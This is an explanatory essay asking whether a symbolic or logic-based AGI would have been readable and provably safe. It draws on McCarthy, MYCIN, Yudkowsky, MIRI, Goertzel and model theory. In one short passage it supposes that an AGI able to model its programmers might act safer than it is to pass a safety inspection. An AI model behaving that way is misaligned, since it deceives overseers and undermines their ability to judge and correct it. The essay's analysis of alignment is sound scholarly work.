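# Would a symbolic or logic-based AGI have been legible and verifiable?

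## What a symbolic or logic-based AGI would have been

In symbolic artificial intelligence, a program stores its knowledge as explicit statements and draws conclusions by applying rules to them. When the statements belong to a formal logic, researchers call the approach logic-based or logical AI. An artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine that could handle roughly the range of intellectual tasks that people can, rather than a single one such as chess. A symbolic AGI would have handled that range by applying inference procedures to explicit, discrete representations.

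Nobody has built a symbolic or logic-based AGI. General-purpose AI came from neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers that an automatic training procedure adjusts. The online *Resources for Chapter 2* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a companion to the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls such systems "grown" and contrasts them with traditional handcrafted software. Some of the first people to worry about the dangers of AGI had hoped for a machine whose knowledge and goals a person could read and whose behaviour a mathematician could constrain by proof. The evidence on whether a symbolic AGI would have been such a machine is indirect, because none of it comes from a general intelligence. It comes from expert systems, verified software, and theorems about what programs can and cannot do.

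### Facts, rules and goals

The computer scientist John McCarthy did more than anyone to start the logical approach. His *Concepts of Logical AI* (2000) describes an agent that uses sentences in logic to represent its knowledge of its world, its goals and its current situation. The agent decides what to do by inferring that some action is appropriate to its goals.

A system of this kind has three parts. The knowledge base stores facts and rules. The inference engine is the program that applies the rules to the facts and decides which rule to try next. The goal specifies what the system should find out or bring about.

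One example is a controller for a pump in a cellar, where water collects in a pit called a sump. Its knowledge base holds three facts: the float switch is up, the mains power is on, and 12 millimetres of rain fell overnight. It also holds three rules.

1. If the float switch is up, the sump is full.
2. If the sump is full and the mains power is on, the pump should run.
3. If the pump should run, the outlet valve should open.

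The engine can work forwards from the facts, a method called forward chaining. It compares the conditions of the rules with the facts in the store and finds that rule 1 applies, so it adds "the sump is full". That fact and the fact about the mains satisfy rule 2, so the engine adds "the pump should run". Rule 3 now applies, and the engine adds "the outlet valve should open". No rule adds a new fact after that, so the engine stops.

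Backward chaining starts instead from a goal, such as establishing whether the outlet valve should open. The engine looks for a rule with that conclusion and finds rule 3, which needs "the pump should run". Rule 2 supplies that if the sump is full and there is mains power. The store already lists the mains power. It doesn't list the full sump, but rule 1 supplies that if the float switch is up, which is in the store. Every condition therefore holds, and the valve should open. The engine never used the rainfall, because no rule on the path from the goal needed it. If the store had held no fact about the float switch, the engine could have asked a person. This is how MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, came to question the doctors who consulted it.

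Either way, the engine can keep a rule trace, a record of which rules fired, on which facts and in which order. Much of the appeal of symbolic systems comes from that record. But the rules alone do not show what the system will do in practice, because that also depends on the engine. With thousands of rules, forward chaining may produce many conclusions that nobody wanted, while backward chaining may follow many paths that lead nowhere.

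### McCarthy's advice taker

This division of labour was already present in the paper that began the logical approach, *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960), which McCarthy gave at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958. The paper proposed a program called the advice taker, which people would improve "merely by making statements to it", with little or no knowledge of its internal workings. In a progress report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, McCarthy and Minsky described it as a system for instructing a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences, so that people could give it facts as well as commands.

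McCarthy wanted a program that reasoned in sentences so that one could instruct it as one instructs a person. A programmer can represent behaviour in a nerve net or a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer), but he argued that a small and interesting change in behaviour has no simple representation in those forms. He also knew of no way to express abstractions except in language. Readability was a by-product of this aim, and safety played no part in his argument.

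His worked example was a trip to the airport. The premises include that I am at my desk, that the desk and the car are at home, and that home and the airport are both in the county, along with rules about where one can walk and where one can drive. The goal is written as another premise, want(at(I, airport)). The final rule is to do y if a course of action that begins with y leads from the present situation to something wanted. The advice taker would start from the goal and search for relevant premises. It would then work forwards from those premises to deduce that walking to the car and driving leads to the airport. From this it would deduce do(go(desk, car, walking)) and carry it out.

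Choosing which premises to reason from was harder than deducing conclusions from them. McCarthy wrote that any intelligence the advice taker had would lie in the procedures that made this choice, since applying the deduction routine to everything the program knew would take too long. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who commented on the paper at the symposium, thought that how to make the choice was the decisive question and complained that McCarthy had left it to another paper. McCarthy did propose that the advice taker's heuristics (rules of thumb for searching) be stated in the same language as its facts. Earlier programs, such as Newell, Simon and Shaw's Logic Theory Machine, kept their heuristics in the program code.

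That matters for legibility, which is how well a person can tell what a system's parts represent and do by inspecting them. Someone who could read every premise in the advice taker, but not its method of choosing among them, would have missed most of what determined its behavior. In 1958 the advice taker was still a plan that McCarthy had not started to program.

### Three machines under one name

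"Symbolic AGI" can refer to at least three designs, and people who disagree about it often have different ones in mind.

The most literal version of a symbolic AGI is a hand-written knowledge base. People enter facts and rules one by one, and an inference engine reasons over them. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* describes logic-based AI this way, as typically hand-coded statements with meanings fixed by the logic's axioms. It is a 2013 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied how to make AGI safe. The best-known attempt to build such a knowledge base is Cyc, a long effort to write down common sense in logical form.

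In the second design, people write only a learning algorithm, which then produces the knowledge. Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, suggested telling this design from a hand-written knowledge base by checking whether the source code itself contains facts such as "tires are usually black". If it does not, the code must define some way of learning them. The procedure that trains a neural network is also short, so a short learning algorithm would not by itself make a system symbolic. The learner would be symbolic if its output were explicit concepts, rules or programs in a format that its designers chose and understand. That output might not stay readable. Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, imagined a clean, carefully commented program for general intelligence and guessed that, after enough learning and self-modification, "eventually it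 looks like noise". He labelled this intuitive speculation, and it concerns the learned content, not the code that people wrote.

The third design is a modular agent, a decision procedure with a separate world model and utility function. The world model supplies probabilities: how likely is each outcome, given each action? The utility function gives each outcome a number. The decision procedure picks the action with the highest expected utility,

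EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o of action a. Give the pump controller a utility of 1 for a dry cellar and 0 for a flooded one. If its model puts the chance of a dry cellar at 0.99 with the pump running and 0.60 with the pump off, the expected utilities are 0.99 and 0.60, and it runs the pump. A person can read the goal and the formula at a glance. Where the 0.99 came from may be another story, because nothing in the design requires the world model to consist of readable sentences.

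The purest example of such an AGI exists only as mathematics. Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* defines an agent called AIXI, which considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses actions to maximise its expected total reward. No computer could run AIXI exactly, because it is incomputable. Nor can its goal be edited at will, since it pursues whatever reward signal it receives from outside. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the definition to a broad class of other utility functions, partly because AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) may call for one that is "modular and user-specifiable". MIRI's research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*,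 also separates goals from the rest of the design, with different headings for realistic world-models, decision theory and value specification.

Built systems can also mix readable and unreadable parts. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, combined a search through possible moves with a neural network that judged positions. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *limits to legibility* points out that people can lay out the search as a series of board states but can't easily explain the network's judgement of how promising a position is, and that this judgement is the more important part.

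Arguments about one design often do not apply to another. The labour of typing in the world's facts is a serious problem for a hand-written knowledge base, but a learner avoids it. Learned structures may not stay readable, which is a concern for the learner and for the modular agent's world model, but not for rules that a person wrote by hand. The modular agent could also pursue a badly chosen utility function with great competence, a danger that does not arise for a knowledge base that only answers queries, because it has no such function to maximise.

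Arguments for legibility are also hard to extend from human-written theories to an AGI. MIRI quotes a 1988 passage by Galliers which praises theories written as logical axioms because their "properties, interrelationships and inferences are open to examination". That fairly describes axioms that people wrote in terms they already had, but it is a conjecture about a million axioms that a machine wrote in its own terms.

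### Five properties that are easy to confuse

"Legible and verifiable" also combines several properties. The table separates five of them, and its right-hand column shows how a system could have each property without the next.

| Property | What it means | Having it without the next |
|---|---|---|
| Readable parts | A person can tell what each fact and rule represents and does. | Every rule is in plain English, but the control panel always displays "started because sump full", even when a weekly test timer started the pump. |
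| Faithful explanation | The explanation reports the factors that actually produced the output. | A chess program logs every position and score behind its move, yet nobody can name its next move without repeating the search. |
| Predictable behaviour | A person can say in advance what the system will do, or what it will never do. | For ten years the caretaker has watched the pump start at the same water level, but nobody has written a specification, let alone a proof. |
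| A proved program | A mathematical proof shows that the program meets its specification, a formal statement of what it must or must not do. | The code provably starts the pump whenever the float switch signals "up". The float jams and the cellar floods. |
| A guaranteed outcome | The result that people wanted is certain to come about in the world. | (Last in the list.) |

A system can have one property on the list without having another. A sealed thermostat is predictable to anyone who has lived with it, but its owner cannot read its parts. A proof makes a program somewhat predictable, because anyone who trusts the proof can say that the program will never violate its specification, but it does not help predict anything the specification leaves out.

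Readable parts don't guarantee faithful explanations, because additional software has to produce the explanations. Scott, Clancey and colleagues reported in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that MYCIN could read and translate its own medical rules, but that its explanation routines did not read the code of the rule interpreter (MYCIN's inference engine). The routines relied instead on what programmers had built into them about the interpreter. Such an explanation may well be accurate, but that depends on whether the programmers described the engine correctly, which can't be determined by reading the medical rules.

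The difference between proving a program correct and guaranteeing its outcome also came up at Teddington. Bar-Hillel objected that "walk from your desk to your car" could not seriously follow from McCarthy's premises. He pointed out that a taxi might be cheaper, that the traveller might cancel the flight, and that the example left out time. McCarthy replied that the logic was "intended to be faultless although its premises cannot be guaranteed", which means the traveller could still miss the plane after a valid deduction. He added that the program was supposed to conclude with the instruction to walk to the car, not the statement that the traveller is at the airport.

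Formal verification, the practice of proving that a program meets its specification, has the same limit on a larger scale. A proof about events in the world, not just the code, needs an environment model, which is a set of formal assumptions about the hardware, the sensors and the people nearby. In a 1993 passage that MIRI quotes, the safety researcher John Fox observed that formal methods are only as sound as the specifier's ability to anticipate the conditions and hazards that may arise in use. In the cellar example, the specifier would have had to anticipate that the float could jam.

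## What early Friendly AI and agent-foundations researchers expected of it

Much of the hope for a provable AGI came from Eliezer Yudkowsky's work on "Friendly AI". *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) uses the term for AI systems that can make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit people without harming them. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the nonprofit that later became MIRI.

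In his early texts, Yudkowsky wanted the builders of an AI to understand its algorithm and to prove that its goals would stay fixed. He expected the machine to find out most of the facts for itself, although people often assume that he wanted a classical symbolic AI, with a huge store of hand-written facts that somebody could check line by line.

### An understood algorithm

*Creating Friendly AI* begins by describing perfect software, before considering any trade-offs. The software would take twenty lines of code, and its designers would know that it was perfectly reliable, for reasons they could easily explain to non-programmers. Yudkowsky meant this as an ideal and did not predict that anyone would reach it. Because a list of the right actions for every circumstance would take far more than twenty lines, he added that a Friendly AI must not need explicit instructions for every possible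 situation. He required this of real designs as well as perfect ones.

His example is a planet where two factions, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A Friendly traffic controller would aim for fewer accidents and choose the side by finding out which one causes fewer. With a hand-written knowledge base, a person would have typed in "driving on the right is safer", and if that person was wrong, the machine would have been wrong too.

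*Creating Friendly AI* says little about how an AI would work apart from its goal system. The Alignment Forum's entry on the book describes its subject as the design of goal systems, rather than the architecture of intelligence or the content of the goals. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) suggested in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that even the content need not be programmed in directly, since an AI might learn human values by observing people, asking them questions or scanning their brains. They preferred this to a fixed set of commands that had "sounded like good ideas at the time".

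Yudkowsky's hostility to neural networks probably encouraged the misreading. Yudkowsky (2006) compared some early enthusiasts for neural networks to alchemists, who expected gold without being able to say what would produce it. He feared that researchers would reach AGI by accumulating algorithms that worked, without deeply understanding how the combined system did. A sprawling hand-written knowledge base could fit that description too.

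Nor did he think that the symbolic tradition had earned much trust. When Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, warned that purely hopeful expectations had been a problem in AI research before, they cited Drew McDermott's 1976 critique of the symbolic programs of his day. (Nick Bostrom is a philosopher who was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.)

### Why proof, and proof of what

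Yudkowsky argued for proof in the 2006 draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which Oxford University Press published as a chapter in 2008. He was answering people who told him Friendly AI was impossible because a powerful enough AI could rewrite its own code and break any constraint.

He replied that being able to change one's goals is no reason to want to. He would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy committing murder, because he currently prefers that people not die. Suppose the pump controller from the previous section could swap its goal of a dry cellar for a goal of saving electricity. It would evaluate the swap by its current goal. If it keeps that goal, it will run the pump, which has an expected utility of 0.99. If it swaps, it will leave the pump off, which has an expected utility of only 0.60 by the current goal. So it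 keeps its goal, provided that it correctly predicts what the swap would do.

That leaves mistakes. An AI could want to keep its goals and still damage them while rewriting itself. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought that it might need to make a million changes to its code, one after another, without a single catastrophic one. Even a very small error rate is too high for that. If each change independently had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goals, the chance of getting through all million safely would be

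(1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37.

This is why Yudkowsky looked to the way engineers check computer chips. A chip might have 155 million transistors, and its maker can't patch it after selling it. An engineer chooses the next lemma, an intermediate result on the way to the full proof. A theorem-proving program then finds a formal proof of that lemma, and a much simpler program checks every step. The engineer's choices guide the theorem prover through an exponentially growing number of possibilities that it couldn't search alone. People alone would miss errors in a proof of ten billion steps, but with the programs' help they can make it as reliable as a proof of ten steps.

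Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might verify changes to its own code in the way that engineers verify chips. He called this "one way a true AI might remain knowably stable in its goals" and said that he would not explore it in detail. Extending the method to a self-modifying AGI was a conjecture. When agent-foundations researchers later tried to make the idea precise, they encountered the Löbian obstacle, a difficulty in getting a system to trust the proofs of a successor that reasons as it does.

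The proof was meant to cover only what the AI was trying to do. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that people may be able to guarantee this, but that nobody can guarantee the final outcome of an agent's dealings with its environment. In their example, inspecting Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, might reveal that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones, but could not establish that it would win. They thought stronger guarantees were possible for motives than for outcomes because code runs on a chip, which is an almost perfectly deterministic environment.

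They also gave up on predicting the machine's individual actions. Bostrom and Yudkowsky pointed out that if Deep Blue's programmers had typed in what they thought was a good move for every position, it would have played no better than they did. To build a program that could beat Kasparov, the programmers had to let it choose moves they could not foresee, though they could still expect those moves to lead towards a win.

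Yudkowsky made the same point with the example of a friend driving to the airport. A passenger who doesn't know the city can't predict each turn, but can confidently predict that they will arrive at the airport just from knowing that the friend is trying to get there.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued that designers could not check an AGI's behaviour in every situation, because it would meet many they had never imagined. A toaster's designer imagines bread going in, and the toaster may catch fire if someone puts a cloth in it, because nothing inside it represents what it is for. An AGI's designers would have to specify that its actions should have no harmful consequences, which is useful only if the AGI itself works out what those consequences would be. Verification therefore has to establish what the system is trying to do, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought this would be harder than inspecting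 power-plant software for bugs.

MIRI (2014) added a second reason. An AGI that could model its environment could also model its programmers, including their beliefs about it. If passing a safety inspection served its goals, it might act to look safer than it was. Good behaviour under test would then be weak evidence of safety, which makes it more valuable to be able to read the goal directly.

Soares and Fallenstein's research agenda also treats goals separately from the rest of the design. If an AGI's goals and decision-making were separate from its world model, people could prove things about them even if the world model was too complicated for anyone to read. This is a much weaker requirement than making the whole system readable.

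### The "common view" of transparent methods

Engineers who worked on safety-critical systems had a more literal hope for readable AI. In 1977 the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden asked whether any ways of writing programs would tend to keep control in human hands, and answered in part that programs should be "intelligible and explicit". Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, quoted her in MIRI's post *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, which set out what he called a common view of the subject, though he found it hard to say whether the field had a consensus.

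On the common view, testing a system from the outside gives some confidence in it, and people can check it in more ways if they can see how it works. Logic-based systems are typically more transparent than statistical ones, but many of the most useful methods in AI are among the least transparent. Muehlhauser tentatively concluded that people who want safe AI could put a disproportionate share of research funding into transparent methods and into making opaque methods less opaque.

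One of his sources was a hypothetical case in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, in which a bank uses a machine-learning algorithm to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. The algorithm never sees the applicants' race, yet the approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to find out why, but if it is a decision tree (a branching series of questions) or a Bayesian network (a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them), an auditor may discover that it uses the addresses of people who were born or used to live in poor areas.

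This case is weaker evidence for the legibility of symbolic AGI than it may seem. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were comparing programs that all learn from data, including Bayesian networks, which are a statistical method. They were also discussing a program with one narrow task. When they turned to AGI later in the chapter, they did not claim that an auditor could trace each of an AGI's decisions.

Muehlhauser himself had three doubts about the common view.

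- He didn't know how transparency changes with scale. A logical AI with 200 rules might be more transparent than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but he was unsure about 100,000 of each. One can at least ask the network how probable it takes some statement to be. A set of rules may have no answer, because the rules may neither prove the statement nor refute it.
- He wondered whether "logic-based" was even the right category. In principle people can use either logic or a Bayesian network to express a probabilistic model of the world, so the label may not reliably predict how transparent the result is. In a footnote he added that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept is not necessarily any clearer than a large neural network.
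- He asked how much transparency belongs to the system and how much to the interface through which people inspect it. Bad interfaces have contributed to real disasters. US forces shot down Iran Air Flight 655 partly because the display of a warship's missile system was unclear.

These doubts are serious because the logical systems people have found readable were all far smaller than an AGI. Muehlhauser raised the doubts as open questions and did not try to settle them.

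### The hope in seven premises

Anyone who thinks that a symbolic AGI would have been legible and verifiable in the fullest sense has to believe seven things.

1. People can read the symbols. When the machine stores "the sump is full", that statement plays the role in its reasoning that the English words suggest.
2. The rule trace gives the real reasons for what the machine did, including why the inference engine tried one rule before another.
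3. The symbols and the trace both stay readable as the system grows and learns.
4. Someone who knows the rules can foresee the behaviour.
5. Proofs about the program tell people something about what will happen in the world.
6. Those proofs still hold after the system has modified itself or built a successor.
7. The goal that people wrote down is the goal they meant.

None of the early texts defends the whole list. The common view relies mostly on symbols and traces being readable, and Muehlhauser doubted that they would stay readable at scale. Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought people could foresee only the general direction of the machine's efforts, not its individual actions. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected proofs to cover the agent's motives but explicitly gave up on proving outcomes.

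Yudkowsky's hope depended most on the last two premises. If the last one fails, the result is what he called a "philosophical failure", in which the AI works as intended but its builders were trying to build the wrong thing, so their success helps nobody. He distinguished this from a "technical failure", in which the AI doesn't work the way its builders think it does. No proof about the code protects against a philosophical failure, and a proof that the goal will never change would guarantee that a wrong goal is permanent.

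So evidence about one premise may matter a great deal to one version of the hope and hardly at all to another. Finding that the traces of old expert systems were misleading would badly weaken the common view, but it would weaken Yudkowsky's much less, because he never proposed to rely on reading traces. His approach did require people to understand the algorithm and the goal system well enough to prove things about them.

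### Security through restricted construction

One general argument for the hope doesn't depend on logic or symbols. People who want a complicated thing to be secure should restrict how they build it, because securing it afterwards is much harder if they build it by any method that works.

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it computes a given function, such as multiplication. Yudkowsky argued that engineers can still build chips that multiply reliably because they "deliberately use designs that they can understand", rather than picking a chip at random from all possible chips and trying to work out what it does. Similarly, a civil engineer only has to design one bridge that will hold a 30-ton lorry, not determine whether an arbitrary structure would, and she can leave a safety margin in case her calculations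 are slightly off.

A small program shows how much difference this makes. It starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. Starting from 6, it goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2, and stops at 1. The program has stopped for every number anyone has tried, but nobody has proved that it always will. The claim that it always stops is called the Collatz conjecture, and mathematicians have worked on it for decades.

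A programmer who needs a program that is certain to stop can add a counter that ends the loop after 1,000 steps. Proving that the program stops is then trivial and doesn't require solving the Collatz conjecture. But the new program fails on some numbers that the old one could handle, such as 2 to the power of 1,001, which needs 1,001 halvings to reach 1.

I think the best reason to take the early hope for provable AI seriously is that designers can choose a program whose properties they can prove. Critics sometimes argue that provable AI was always a fantasy because nobody can prove much about an arbitrary intelligent program, but designers don't have to work with an arbitrary one. Similarly, Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding how arbitrary programs behave, but people can still prove that a particular calculator program adds correctly.

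But the argument favours restricted methods of construction, which need not be symbolic. It would support a training procedure that could only produce networks with some proven safety property, but not a tangle of hand-written rules. It also gives no reason to think that restricted methods can produce general intelligence. Multiplication and holding up 30 tons are easy to specify, but nobody has written a comparable specification for an AGI. The restrictions that make a proof possible might, like the 1,000-step counter, rule out some of what people wanted the machine to do.

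### Goertzel's objection

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel was familiar with this hope when he attacked it. His praise for *Creating Friendly AI* appears in the book's opening pages, and he later held the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute while it helped fund OpenCog, his own AGI project. He published his criticism in October 2010 in a blog post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies reposted.

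The "Scary Idea" was that anyone who builds an advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to cause human extinction. Goertzel thought AGI was risky but said he had never seen a clear argument for the Scary Idea. He also doubted, for several reasons, that provably safe AGI was feasible.

He pointed out that a mathematical proof applies to the real world only under certain assumptions, and that advocates rarely explained whose assumptions would count. Computers are physical objects, so a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance if physicists revised the laws it relied on. He argued that a proof also couldn't rule out surprises from outside, such as aliens waiting to eat humanity once it became clever enough.

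He also thought "Friendliness" was too vague to turn into a precise goal. People grasp human values largely through experience and empathy, and he expected an AGI to learn them best by interacting with people, a process whose results are hard to guarantee.

Finally, he doubted that anyone could prove that a practical AGI would never stray far from its initial goal, even granting all the assumptions about physics. He strongly suspected that any system that reached high intelligence with realistic computing resources would have "a nontrivial degree of fundamental unpredictability". He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that he considered a possible path to provable safety, but it would have needed far too much computing power to be practical.

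Yudkowsky and colleagues published their summary of Friendly AI in the same year. It answers part of Goertzel's argument, though they didn't write it as a reply to him. His point about aliens doesn't count against them, because they had already said that they can't guarantee outcomes. His point about physics is also much weaker, because a proof about an AI's motives needs only the assumption that the chip will keep executing its code correctly.

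They are less convincing on human values. They agreed with Goertzel that an AGI might have to learn these from people but, unlike him, thought guarantees were still possible. Somebody would still have to specify what counts as learning them correctly, and in their summary they offer only rough suggestions, such as telling the machine to do what people would ask for if they knew everything it knows.

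The dispute over unpredictability is partly about what can't be predicted. Bostrom and Yudkowsky readily conceded that nobody could foresee an AGI's individual actions. Goertzel doubted that anyone could guarantee even its goals. The example of Deep Blue doesn't resolve that doubt, because Deep Blue never rewrote its own code.

Both sides were arguing from conjecture. Goertzel cited neuroscience and his own design work, neither of which proves that efficient intelligence must be unpredictable. Yudkowsky and colleagues could point to Gödel machines, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for programs that, under certain assumptions, make provably optimal improvements to themselves, but they called such designs "toy systems". Goertzel proposed instead to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, study how they behaved, and develop a theory of AGI ethics from the results.

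## Whether readable symbols mean what their names say

The first of the seven premises is that a machine's symbols mean what their English names suggest. An AI researcher argued against this in 1976, when symbolic programs dominated the field.

### Wishful names

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained that his colleagues gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL, which he called "wishful mnemonics". As the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's later put it, such names describe what the programmer would like the program to do rather than what it does. A computer runs a routine the same way whatever it is called, so the name UNDERSTAND is no evidence that the routine understands anything. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes McDermott's verdict that a researcher who uses such a name is "(until proven innocent)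 merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, himself most of all.

McDermott proposed calling the routine G0034 instead and seeing whether its author could still convince anyone that G0034 implemented some part of understanding. He recommended the same test for facts. Programs of the time might store the statement IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND), meaning that happiness is a state of mind. With the last symbol renamed, the statement becomes IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which he thought looked much more dubious.

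Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* makes the test harsher by replacing every name, which leaves G1071(G1072, G1073). Nobody could tell whether that statement is about happiness or hamburgers. He wrote that the suggestive English names "don't grow back" if you delete them.

### Renaming a five-node network

A three-symbol statement is easy to criticize because it contains so little. A fairer test is a small causal network, which people often hold up as a model of clarity. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (Wentworth, 2022) uses one with five nodes. The season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make a pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The test is to replace these labels with random strings.

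| Original label | New label | Direct causes, under the new labels |
|---|---|---|
| season | qf3 | none |
| rain | zk8 | qf3 |
| sprinkler | mv1 | qf3 |
| wet | tb6 | zk8, mv1 |
| slippery | hj4 | tb6 |

A reader can still see a good deal, including that qf3 affects hj4 only through tb6. Anyone who knows the value of tb6 therefore learns nothing more about hj4 from the other three nodes.

The arithmetic survives too. Suppose that on a spring day the chance of rain is 0.5, the chance that the sprinkler runs is 0.2, and neither affects the other. Suppose also that the pavement is wet exactly when at least one of them occurs. Then

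P(wet) = 1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.6, and

P(sprinkler | wet) = 0.2 / 0.6 ≈ 0.33.

Finding the pavement wet raises the probability that the sprinkler ran from 0.2 to about 0.33. Learning that it rained then lowers the probability back to 0.2, because the rain accounts for the wet pavement. The renamed network gives the same three numbers for mv1, and a reader could work out from them that zk8 and mv1 are rival explanations of tb6.

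But the reader could not work out that tb6 has anything to do with pavements. Wentworth points out that the same mathematics could describe his sleep: the season affects the temperature of his room and how much he exercises, both of those affect how well he sleeps, and his sleep affects how much he gets done the next day. The reader also could not tell which of zk8 and mv1 was the rain, because swapping them leaves the arrows unchanged. Their probabilities differ, but a number such as 0.5 does not show that a variable stands for rain.

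Someone who already knew that the network was about a pavement might do better. If mv1 were common in only one of the four seasons, it would probably be the sprinkler, and that season would probably be summer. The extra information would come from the reader's knowledge of gardens. The psychologist Stevan Harnad similarly argued in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) that code-breakers can decipher ancient languages only because they already have a first language and experience of the world.

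So after the nodes are renamed, a reader can still see the network's structure but cannot tell what the network is about. The structure is useful because it shows which nodes can influence which. But an inspector who wants to know whether a machine plans to flood a cellar also needs to know what the nodes represent.

### A node and a neuron

Wentworth used the renamed network to argue against the common belief that logical and causal models are readable and neural networks are not. He defined interpretability as connecting the symbols or quantities inside a model to things outside it. In a neural network, that might mean finding a neuron (one of its simple computing units) that responds reliably to trees. The equivalent for a logical system is finding out what a node corresponds to in the world without relying on its label. He thought these were basically the same problem, and that people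 were no better at solving it for nodes than for neurons. He suggested it was lucky that neural networks were winning, because nobody is tempted to think they understand an unlabelled neuron.

A commenter on the post agreed with its main point but thought the title claimed too much, because it ignored how many unlabelled parts each approach needs. If a probabilistic program can solve a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters and a neural network needs 5,000, the program is obviously easier to interpret. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion, the ratio is the same, but nobody can interpret either. The commenter expected an AGI to be in the second situation, with billions of unlabelled nodes that it had inferred from data, and suggested a title saying that logical systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

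That seems the more defensible claim. It also makes much of the dispute about how many parts a symbolic AGI would have needed, which the renaming test can't be used to determine. Nobody knows that number, so the commenter's figure of billions is a conjecture.

### What the author of a label adds

Wentworth's comparison also leaves out the person who wrote the label. That person called a node "sprinkler" because they wanted it to represent the sprinkler, and they probably wrote the code that sets its value, perhaps from a sensor on the valve. Nobody intended any particular neuron in a trained network to represent trees. An inspector who ignores the node's label therefore ignores evidence about how the system was built.

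The evidence is fallible, though, because a program may not do what its programmer intended. If the float in the pump controller jams in the raised position, the controller will store "the sump is full" even when the sump is empty. The symbol tracks the position of the float, so its English name is accurate only while the float works.

Later changes can do more damage. Suppose an engineer wants the pump to run for a minute every Monday as a test. The quickest way is to write a new rule that adds "the sump is full" at nine o'clock, since the existing rules will then start the pump. A year later a colleague adds a rule that texts the owner a flood warning whenever the sump is full, and the owner starts getting one every Monday morning. Each rule looks sensible on its own. The symbol now means something like "start the pump, for whatever reason", but nobody changed its name, and someone who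 read only the flood-warning rule would have no reason to suspect that its meaning had changed.

This reply also depends on there having been an author, so it doesn't help with concepts that a learning algorithm formed for itself.

### Whether more axioms settle the meaning

A defender of logic might answer that five nodes are too few to settle what a symbol means. In a large knowledge base, "rain" would appear in thousands of axioms about clouds, rivers, umbrellas and crops. The sleep story fits the five-node network but would not fit most of those axioms, so the more axioms a system has, the fewer interpretations fit them all.

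This is partly right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* gives the example of a theory with three sentences about sprinters: Bolt is Jamaican, Powell is Jamaican, and Gatlin is not. A model of a theory is an interpretation that makes every sentence of the theory true. The first two sentences alone have a model in which all three names refer to the same man. The third sentence rules that out, because Gatlin must differ from the other two. If we add that Bolt is not Powell and that nobody else exists, every remaining model contains exactly three things, two of which have the property that "is Jamaican" stands for.

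At that point the axioms can do no more. The encyclopedia gives these three models.

| Symbol | Intended model | Shuffled model | Number model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bolt" | Usain Bolt | Justin Gatlin | 3 |
| "Powell" | Asafa Powell | Usain Bolt | 5 |
| "Gatlin" | Justin Gatlin | Asafa Powell | 4 |
| "is Jamaican" | Bolt and Powell | Gatlin and Bolt | the odd numbers, 3 and 5 |

All the sentences are true in each column. In the shuffled model, "Bolt is Jamaican" means that Gatlin belongs to the group made up of Gatlin and Bolt, which he does.

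The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that this trick works in general. We can take any theory and its intended model and shuffle the objects in any way, so that each object has a replacement. Each name now refers to the replacement of the object it used to refer to, and each predicate applies to the replacements of the objects it used to apply to. A sentence that meant a certain object was in a certain group now means that the object's replacement is in the group of replacements, which is true in exactly the same cases. Relations such as "is faster than" work the same way, and so do sentences about "all" or "some" objects, so every sentence keeps its truth value. PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* describes a version in which the word "cat" might apply to cherries.

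This is a theorem, and it refutes the strongest form of the defender's answer. Any new axiom that is true on the intended interpretation is also true on every shuffled one, so no number of axioms can single out the intended one. The problem is worse for theories about infinitely many things. The Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Completeness Theorem*, implies that if a theory in ordinary first-order logic has an infinite model, it also has models of every other infinite size, so its axioms don't even determine how many things they are about.

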